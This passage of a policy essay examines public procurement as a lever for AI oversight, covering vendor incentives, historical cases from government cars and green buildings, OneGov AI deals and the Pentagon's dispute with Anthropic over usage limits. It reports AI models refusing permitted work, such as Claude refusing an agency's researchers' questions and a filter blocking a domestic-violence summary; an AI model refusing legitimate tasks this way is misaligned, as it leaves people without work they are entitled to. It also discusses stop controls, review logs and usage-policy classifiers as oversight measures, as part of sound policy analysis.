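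ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in organisations. A certification body checks, for instance, whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own work. A certified vendor is probably more likely to have someone whose job includes telling customers about changes. But the company could follow all its procedures and still sell a drafting system that hides the original documents. Participants in techUK's workshop wanted individual products to be certified, separately from the accreditation of the companies that make them. City employees told Johnson and her co-authors that they would also like a third party to vet AI systems for them.

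IEEE 3119-2025, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a standard for the purchasing process. According to neuralhorizons, it covers defining the problem, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. It could help an inexperienced office remember to arrange a test before signing. A vendor that cites the standard as proof of its product's quality has misunderstood it.

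An outside audit can come closest to the office's own test if the vendor doesn't control it. Payment by the vendor is a reason for caution, but the allegations against Evolv suggest that control over the test design and the published text matters more. The office should ask for the full report, the original test plan, and the auditor's written confirmation that the vendor changed neither. For other performance claims in a bid, it could borrow the definition of reliable evidence in the FTC's Evolv order, which requires qualified people to conduct and evaluate tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. Requiring such evidence would also stop a bidder from raising its oversight score just by rewriting its answer.

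Small offices could share an auditor. If an audit of the drafting system cost £100,000, twenty offices could pay £5,000 each to learn how accurate the drafts are, whether the stop control works and what the logs contain. Each office would still have to test its own caseworkers with planted errors, because workload and experience differ between offices.

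## When vendors change their products for a buyer

Suppose the acceptance test shows that the drafting system takes ten minutes to stop, and the benefits office wants it to stop within 60 seconds. The vendor could improve the product it sells to everyone, build a special version for the office, or decline the sale. Claimants elsewhere benefit only if there is spillover, meaning that a feature built for one buyer ends up in the product sold to everyone.

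### What the vendor weighs

In an invented example, a faster stop control costs £150,000 to build, and the office's five-year contract would bring the vendor £450,000 in profit before any spending on the control. Testing and updating a separate version for the office would cost another £80,000 a year, or £400,000 over the contract, so the vendor would lose £100,000. If it put the control in its standard product instead, it would make £300,000. Few customers would object to a faster stop, so the vendor includes it for all of them.

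An officer's approval of every refusal is harder to spread, because some customers bought the system to avoid such approvals. Changing the standard product is better for the vendor than building a special version when

*V* > *L* − *X*.

Here *V* is the cost of maintaining a separate version, *L* is the profit lost from customers who leave over the change, and *X* is the profit from customers the change attracts. Suppose the approval step costs as much as the stop control but would lose the vendor £1 million in profit from departing customers and attract no new ones. The vendor would lose money whether it changed the product for everyone or built a separate version, so it declines the sale. If a second office with a similar contract asked for the same step, the separate version would earn £350,000 and the vendor would build it.

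In software, *V* can be very small because an approval step can be a setting. One office can then get that step fairly easily, but the vendor can leave it off for everyone else. Spillover may therefore be weaker than in manufacturing, where a second version can need different parts and a different production line.

The vendor also has to believe that the office might leave. If it thinks the chance of that is only one in three, its expected loss from refusing to build the faster stop control is £150,000, barely more than the cost of building it. The office's threat to leave is more credible if a rival sells a suitable product and can import the office's case histories.

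### Safety standards for government cars

In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA) to set safety standards for the cars that the federal government bought. GSA already had the power to do so but had asked only for equipment that manufacturers offered anyway, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). In June 1965 it published 17 standards for 1967 models, including dual brakes, four-way flashers, padded dashboards and an impact-absorbing steering column. GSA's *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966* reports that the list grew to 26 standards for 1968 models.

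When the 1967 models went on show, Time reported that dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, four-way flashers and extra padding were standard on almost all of them. These features all matched items on GSA's list, and private buyers got them too. This may not have been spillover from GSA's purchasing, though, because federal safety standards for all cars were due to become mandatory with the 1968 models, and Time described the manufacturers as trying to get ahead of the government.

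Manufacturers had also started adding safety equipment before GSA published its list. Lewis wrote in *Report From the Editor* (March 1965) that Chrysler would make rear seat belts standard the next month, and that Ford and American Motors would do so for their 1966 models. General Motors made six safety features standard on its 1966 cars in response to pressure from Congress, according to Time's *Autos*. GSA's list probably gave manufacturers an early specification to design to, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the coming law.

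GM's Frederic Donner told the Senate in 1965 that safety devices had to stay optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item", unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. By that reasoning, federal car purchases alone would not have made a device standard, but a law covering every car would have.

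Manufacturers could also decline to sell. In early 1968, GSA sought 3,177 sedans for about $4.5 million and got one bid, when it usually got three or four. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968), a trade magazine editorial, blamed expensive safety standards and a ten-year-old legal limit of $1,500 per car. Dealers were paying more than $1,900 for similar cars. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suggested that Ford, GM and Chrysler were running an undeclared boycott. The price limit seems a sufficient explanation, since the manufacturers had to meet the safety standards on cars for private buyers too. An AI buyer that wants better controls but bases its budget on the price of older products may also get only one bid.

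In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to "again undertake" standards for government cars that went beyond the legal minimum. The word "again" suggests that GSA had stopped setting them. Public buyers of AI may likewise ask for no more than the legal minimum once the EU's oversight duties take effect.

### Airbags for 5,000 Fords

In the 1980s, the General Services Administration (GSA) asked for 5,000 cars with airbags. According to Nader's *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, GM opposed the specification but Ford was willing to meet it, so GSA had a supplier despite the objection of a much larger company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covered the extra cost, an estimated $1,050 per car, according to the GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). The total for the order was about $5.25 million.

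In her remarks for the delivery ceremony, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Transportation Secretary Dole hoped that the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted them. The technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System* describes Ford offering them to commercial fleets. GSA bought another 1,500 airbag cars for $12 million in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

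The purchase's effect on other carmakers is less certain. In 1988, Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). But the government's airbag cars were Fords, and Chrysler had to meet new federal requirements by the 1990 model year. The purchase may have made those requirements easier to defend by showing that a manufacturer could build airbags in quantity.

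It also produced data other buyers could use. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which airbags deployed in the federal Fords and a group of converted police cars. None caused a severe or critical injury, and he knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed. He had no comparison group. GAO had warned that the projects were too small to measure the effect on injuries, but it expected them to show how reliable airbags were and whether fleet drivers would accept them. A benefits office that paid for a better review screen and published its test results would give other offices similar information.

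### Green buildings in California

The strongest evidence of spillover comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied city policies that required green construction only for municipal buildings. Most of the policies specified LEED, a private US certification for environmentally friendly buildings. They examined whether private developers in those cities would seek it too.

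Simcoe and Toffel's data covered 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green policies tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect. They therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered vehicles, which they used as a measure of local environmental preferences.

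Private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED in the adopting cities than in the matched cities, an increase of about 30%. Neighbouring cities without a policy also had 12% more registrations than their own matched group. An adopting city might have favoured green projects when it issued building permits, but that wouldn't explain the increase in neighbouring cities, where it doesn't issue permits.

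The results were weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after a policy. The rise in private registrations was statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the adopting cities. The sample of 26 adopters could have been too small to detect a real effect, but unmeasured differences between cities could also explain part of the 30%.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies worked by ending a stalemate. Architects and builders had little reason to train in LEED until developers wanted it, and developers were reluctant to commit until they could hire trained people. Municipal projects gave the professionals a guaranteed market. In adopting cities, 22% more of them became accredited, although this result was only marginally statistically significant. The effect on developers was no larger in cities with greener tastes, so publicity for LEED probably wasn't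 the main cause.

AI oversight may face a similar deadlock. Vendors are reluctant to build review tools that few buyers request, and auditors don't specialise in testing controls that few products have. A group of public buyers could give both a reason to start. AI oversight also has no settled standard yet, much as LEED was still becoming the main standard during the study.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where governments buy little or where private buyers gain few direct benefits. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on building maintenance and repair, far more than their share of most markets. Studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite also found that LEED-certified buildings earned 3–5% higher rents. A company that requires an officer's approval spends staff time immediately, while the benefits may go to the claimants. Insurers and banks that worry about lawsuits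 have more reason to follow a public buyer's example than companies whose mistakes rarely come to light.

The study also counted buildings registered for certification and did not measure the energy they saved. Vendors might likewise adopt an oversight label without helping officers catch more errors. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that suppliers may do only slightly more than a sharp cut-off requires.

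### Where purchasing rules may achieve less

US accessibility law looks closer to AI, since it covers software. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors often respond with a standard form describing how far a product meets the accessibility standards. The form makes products easier to compare, but vendors usually complete it themselves, and it doesn't show whether they changed anything for the government. Other disability laws and private customers also press vendors to make products accessible, so it would be hard to credit an improvement to government purchasing alone. A public AI buyer that accepts a vendor's own description of its stop control would have the same problem with self-reporting.

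A government can also recommend a safety feature without buying it. Fleet Management Weekly reported that while regulators were promoting crash-avoidance technology, only 715 of the 210,000 vehicles that GSA leased to federal agencies (about 0.3%) had it. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to expect large federal orders.

### The government's share of AI revenue

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that how much this sum matters to the company depends on the date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts its third-quarter revenue for 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, which was therefore below $5.6 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct.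 31, 2026* (2026), the company's latest filing gives a run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of about $81 billion.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Share equal to $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Under $5.6 billion | Over 1.8% |
| Run rate stated in May 2026 | Over $47 billion | About 0.2% |
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | About 0.12% |

The ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement, so actual payments may have been much lower. But it excludes other government sales, including those through resellers and contractors such as Palantir. Anthropic's total government revenue could be several times the ceiling and still be a small part of its business.

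PYMNTS puts OpenAI's annualized revenue near $50 billion, while a press report in September put it at nearly $70 billion. Even if OpenAI earned the full $200 million of its Pentagon award in one year, that would be 0.3% to 0.4% of its revenue. If sales were all that mattered, few companies would redesign their main product to keep a customer of that size.

### AI for a dollar

Some of the federal government's AI purchases brought vendors almost no revenue. Under OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates technology deals for the whole government, agencies could get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for $0.47 to $1 per agency, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 AI orders through OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access.

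GSA could offer vendors access to millions of potential users, and the vendors presumably wanted future sales. Those prospects gave it more leverage than an agency gets from threatening to withhold a one-dollar payment. GSA had the most leverage before those users had built their work around the products. It could have asked for review logs or a better stop control in return for access.

OpenAI's introductory $1 deal expired on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay half the usual price for what they use, under terms that run through 2028. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* mentions training and data safeguards but no oversight features, though the full agreement may contain some. Anthropic's $1 offer expired a month later, and agencies now get 40% off, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

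Neither new deal requires a minimum purchase, so an agency keeps some leverage because it can move its work to a rival without breaking a spending commitment. Switching can still be expensive, because the agency has to retrain staff, rebuild its connections to other software and repeat its tests.

GSA says its AI deals saved about $1.6 billion. If it measured this against the vendors' ordinary prices, agencies could pay roughly that much more without the discounts, although they would probably buy less. An agency that can't afford the higher price and can't work without the tool is in a weak position to ask for better controls.

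Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. A buyer this dependent has little chance of convincing the vendor that it will leave over a missing feature.

### Leverage beyond the contract

Governments can influence a vendor's other sales. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reports that after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, the company's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. The lawyer had reason to stress the damage, and some customers may have worried more about their own defence work than about Claude. But the designation threatened far more revenue than the $200 million agreement was worth. Anthropic still refused to drop its limits, so even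 strong leverage doesn't guarantee that a vendor will comply.

A benefits office can't threaten a vendor like that, but a government can make a feature a condition of entering a whole market. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, already does this for security. A vendor deciding whether to meet its requirements considers all the agencies it could then sell to, not just one contract. If such a programme also required a working stop control and usable logs, vendors would have a much stronger reason to build them than a single tender would give.

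A vendor also gains more from meeting a requirement that many kinds of buyers share. If hospitals, banks and benefits offices all wanted the same kind of review log, the vendor could spread the cost of building it across all of them. Axios argues that Pentagon requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems, though it gives no example of a product feature that spread this way.

Public buyers usually have more leverage over application vendors than over model developers. Suppose a company sells only benefits software and takes in £12 million a year. Bid B's price of £360,000 would be 3% of its revenue, and ten such contracts would be 30%. For a developer with Anthropic's run rate, £360,000 would be less than 0.001% of annual revenue.

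The application vendor also controls most of what the benefits office wants, including the approval step and the limits on data access. But it may have few competitors. An office that has used one company's software for ten years may be an important customer and still find it very hard to leave.

### AI changes that followed a buyer's demand

The best-supported examples in AI are product versions made for government. OpenAI and xAI introduced government product suites before they joined OneGov, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, and Anthropic sells Claude for Government. Some models are available in environments with FedRAMP authorisation, so vendors adapt their products to meet a condition of entry. But these changes mainly concern security and don't show that a vendor would slow its product down to give caseworkers time to review.

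OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is weaker evidence. OpenAI changed the terms in March 2026 to say that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon didn't demand the change. Tillipman attributes it to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google. The amendment also changed the contract, but not necessarily the software. The case suggests that a vendor may respond faster to users and employees than to procurement officers.

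Evolv's more sensitive scanner setting came after a failure at a school, but it was meant to improve detection, not oversight. The Chilean complaints tender required an oversight dashboard, but that doesn't prove that the winner delivered one or offered it to other customers.

None of these cases shows a vendor adding an oversight control to its general product because a buyer required it. Showing that would require release notes or tests from before and after the tender, and preferably a comparison with similar products whose buyers made no such demand. Interviews with the vendor's engineers could also reveal whether the change was already planned. For now, the case that buyers can improve oversight throughout the AI market rests mostly on evidence from buildings and, less securely, from cars.

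### Buying together

Offices can increase their leverage by buying jointly. In the earlier example, one office's contract couldn't pay for a special version with an approval step, but two contracts together could. A central buyer can also afford specialists to write the requirement and test it. An official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal health agency, defended OneGov by asking whether 50 agencies should negotiate for similar services when one could do it for all of them.

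Offices can get part of this benefit from common clauses even if they buy separately. If ten offices all ask for a way to stop the system within 60 seconds, the vendor can build one control and sell it to all of them, instead of meeting ten different time limits and definitions of "stop". The offices need to agree on the time limit and the test as well as the wording, because common clauses can leave the important terms blank, as the EU's oversight annex does.

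Joint purchasing can leave buyers with less choice at renewal. A very large contract can exclude small vendors, and if one company wins it, its rivals may stop investing in the market. Buyers could reduce this risk by approving several vendors against the same oversight requirements and letting each office choose among them after its own tests.

A central buyer also has to want better oversight. GSA has publicised OneGov mainly for its discounts, and officials who judge a programme by its savings may give up a control that costs money. A government could also use the same purchasing power to push vendors to remove limits they had chosen to keep.

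## When the buyer wants fewer limits

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which it buys AI services. The term lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. He allowed 180 days for the change, according to Tillipman, and told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This very large buyer wanted fewer limits than its vendor did, whereas the argument for procurement as a safety tool assumes that buyers will want limits.

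### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon already used Anthropic's Claude models under a usage policy for military customers. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction. That demand came a few months before Hegseth's January memo, to which Tillipman traces the conflict. The memo extended the demand to all AI contracts.

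Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI allowed things lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

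At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

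Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes that let the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

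Anthropic's usage policy was a declared limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. The Pentagon could probably have broken its promise without Anthropic finding out, yet it went to great lengths to have the promise removed. This is less odd if officials expected to keep their word, or if they cared mainly about who sets the rules.

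### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed". OpenAI has disclosed only some of the terms. The disclosed terms permit any lawful use and address autonomous weapons and surveillance by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman sees the main difference between the companies as who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted similar limits and left the Pentagon to interpret them.

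The March amendment bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes details on 300 Americans. Unless the undisclosed part of the agreement defines surveillance, the Pentagon could say it never intended to monitor them.

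OpenAI may have secured stronger protection than Anthropic had in one respect. It says it provides the models only through the cloud, runs classifiers that check whether users cross its red lines, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. If these controls work as described, they are the kind of enforced limits a bounded system needs. But outsiders can't test them, and it isn't clear which contract term prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the request to go through. Altman told employees he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

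### Two courts, one record

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August and lost in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the cases rest on the same facts and record.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
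| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish a public critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to follow required procedures | Harmful | Harmless |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts stands |

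The D.C. Circuit's answer depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude's function by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him, but found that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the word should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under the majority's reading, a software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply chain risk. Every model developer also trains its models to behave in some ways and not others, and Henderson's reading would at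 least keep the statute from covering all such training.

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and the wording of the two statutes can't explain why. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed what officials said and did at the time, including Hegseth's post attacking the company's "arrogance". That post supports both accounts, since it also demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

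On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

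The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the California injunction prevents officials from enforcing the broader ban. One part of the government treats Claude as a security risk while GSA offers it to civilian agencies at a discount.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters can remove a president for ordering a bad military operation, but they can't remove a supplier's chief executive for blocking a justified one. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. If each supplier adds its own prohibitions, the military also has to follow differing private rules that no legislature approved. A ban on "mass surveillance" would be hard for an officer to apply under time pressure because the term has no agreed boundary.

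Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Even so, an officer can't reasonably wait for a vendor's permission during an attack.

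A model might also refuse a task without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a model answers 300 test prompts without a refusal, the Pentagon can be 95% confident only that its refusal rate is below about 1%.

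The refusals at the agency are weak evidence about military systems, though. They appear to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

The fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during an operation has even less support. Michael had written that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the Pentagon offered no evidence to the contrary. The government later abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although the D.C. Circuit still gave weight to the company's control over training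 and possible updates. A vendor could also decline to supply the next model, which is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready, as any buyer of critical software should.

All this gives the Pentagon good grounds to buy elsewhere, and the California court agreed it was free to do so. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion, accepting that a "clean break" was reasonable because reviewing each system that used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

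### The case for a developer's refusal

An "any lawful use" term gives a buyer the right to use an AI system for a task, but it doesn't make the system any better at that task. A crane maker that rates its crane for ten tonnes wouldn't sign a contract allowing any lawful load, because the law permits many loads that would bring the crane down. Anthropic made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. It had trained and tested Claude, knew some of the ways Claude failed, and judged it unfit to choose targets without a person involved.

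The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, so it could have checked whether Anthropic was too cautious. If it had shown that the model could tell soldiers from civilians in realistic conditions, Anthropic would have had to defend its limit on other grounds. Nothing in the California court's account suggests that the parties settled the question this way.

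Anthropic's objection to surveillance was only partly about whether its model was fit for the task. A developer can know better than its customer that a model tends to gather too much information. But whether the government should be allowed to combine lawfully obtained records on millions of people is a political question, and an AI company has no special authority to answer it. The company can still refuse to sell for that use, as other businesses refuse work they find wrong. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its founding values, and it accepted that the Pentagon might choose another supplier.

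The two positions are compatible as long as the vendor discloses its limits before the sale and the buyer can realistically choose another vendor. They conflict when the buyer depends on one product, or when the buyer punishes the vendor beyond ending the contract. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the exclusion had harmed Anthropic much, noting that the company's valuation had since reportedly passed $900 billion. Few vendors are in that position, and a small company that earns 30% of its revenue from public benefits offices is likely to remove a limit as soon as those offices demand it.

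Other vendors may draw the same lesson. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former officials who urged the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the statute against domestic vendors whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. It is too early to know whether developers have weakened any safeguards as a result. A housing benefits office would struggle to use the statute, since it would have to show a national security need. But a vendor that sells one model to both civilian and military buyers may set its limits to suit the military.

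### The same power in civilian buying

On 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, GSA published the first draft of its AI clause for civilian contracts. The draft included the oversight duty that GSA later weakened. It also gave agencies a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and banned systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA later dropped both the licence and the ban.

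There is a reasonable argument for the ban. Suppose the drafting system won't summarise a tenant's account of domestic violence because its developer's filter blocks violent material. The tenant may lose housing priority because of a rule meant for other users. An agency shouldn't have to accept that, and a duty to fix such refusals would be useful in any contract.

The March draft went much further. If the vendor's policy forbade customers from turning off the officer's approval of refusals, an agency could still have insisted on turning it off wherever the law allowed automatic refusals, and the vendor couldn't have relied on its policy to say no. A careful agency would have kept the approval step, because nothing in the licence prevented buyers from adding their own limits. But if an agency was careless, its claimants would have lost the vendor's limit without a replacement.

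The same administration also used contracts to add restrictions. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are neutral and nonpartisan, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that a model must not favour. A vendor that breaches these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. In December 2025, OMB turned the order into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04.

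Some of these rules would help the benefits office. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as model cards and usage policies, and for a way to report bad outputs. A test of truthfulness could catch a system that misstates the income limit for housing support. Neutrality is much harder to test, because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. Under these rules, that person works for an administration with strong views about it.

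Between July 2025 and March 2026, the US government used its contracts both to restrict what models say and to try to stop vendors from limiting what models do. A later administration could reverse both policies just as easily. The Biden administration's memo on buying AI, M-24-18, appeared in autumn 2024, and OMB replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025, so an office that built its oversight terms on the first memo had about six months before the rules changed.

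### Contracts or legislation

Tillipman thinks disputes like the Pentagon's show why contracts shouldn't govern military AI. A contract binds only the parties, so Americans whose data the Pentagon analyses have no rights under its agreement with OpenAI. The parties also negotiate in private. OpenAI's full agreement isn't public, and Altman announced changes to its surveillance terms on social media, without a hearing or a vote.

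Enforcement usually comes too late to prevent a violation. Under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor that disputes the government's conduct normally has to keep performing and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model for surveillance its contract forbids, OpenAI might win the dispute two years later, but the Pentagon would already have the information. OpenAI could end the contract, but the government might not give up the technology.

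Statutes share some of these weaknesses, since officials are the first to interpret them and courts often rule long after the event. But Congress can require a judge's approval before officials act, and it can give the people affected a right to sue. A vendor can't secure either in a contract. Tillipman also accepts that the Constitution and existing surveillance law apply to the government whatever its contracts say. She is concerned that officials and companies now settle between themselves how those rules apply to AI.

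Sanchez-Graells, the procurement scholar, objects to the buyer's role as gatekeeper because a public body that wants to use a technology is badly placed to decide whether it should. Sometimes the problem is a lack of skill, as with the blank annexes in the EU clauses. But Hegseth had authority and knew what he wanted. His memo stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Better training for procurement officers wouldn't have changed that decision, because it came from the top of the organisation that would use the AI.

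A buyer's interests can favour oversight, too. The benefits office has some reason to want a working stop control, because it pays to correct wrong refusals and defend appeals, and its managers would prefer to avoid another failure like Robodebt and the public inquiry that would follow. Sanchez-Graells's objection is most persuasive where the harm falls on people who can't easily complain or who never learn that the government used AI on them, and surveillance is the clearest example.

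Procurement's main advantage is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties won't apply to benefits systems until more than six years after that. GSA finished its clause within months. An office buying a system now can put a stop control in the contract without waiting for parliament.

Buyers can also work out the details that a statute leaves open. Legislators can require that people be able to stop a system, but they are unlikely to know whether 60 seconds is fast enough for housing letters. If twenty offices test different limits and publish the results, lawmakers can use that evidence to write a rule. US car safety followed roughly this order in the 1960s, with buyers setting requirements before lawmakers did.

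Tillipman's objection still holds for decisions about what the state may do to people. The benefits office can decide how quickly its system should stop, but its procurement officer shouldn't decide whether software may take away a tenant's income without review. Legislators should decide that, and procurement officers can then turn that decision into requirements that a vendor can build to and the office can test.

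### Duties that would outlast an administration

Congress or a parliament could start by restricting the agency, for example by forbidding it to refuse, reduce or stop a benefit until an official with the authority to decide otherwise has reviewed the case. The law should allow an exception where published tests show that the agency makes fewer harmful errors without that review, since a rule without exceptions could keep a bad arrangement in place for decades. An "any lawful use" contract term would then no longer cover refusals made without the required review, because they would be unlawful.

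A second duty, set by statute, should require anyone selling a system for such decisions to include a working stop control and records from which a reviewer can reconstruct each decision, whatever the contract says. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act and the Act's record-keeping rules will require some of this. In the US, a new head of procurement can currently give up these features in return for a discount. The statutory duty would prevent this by requiring every bidder to supply them.

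Claimants need a way to enforce these duties when officials lose interest. Procurement law mostly allows only losing bidders to bring challenges, so the statute would have to give a tenant the right to see the records behind a refusal and to bring a challenge if a required review did not happen.

Agencies should also have to publish their oversight terms and any waivers, or report them to legislators if the contract is secret. But reporting alone achieves little. When Hegseth designated Anthropic under § 3252, he sent the required letters to congressional committees but didn't describe the less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. A waiver should therefore be invalid until the agency has given its reasons.

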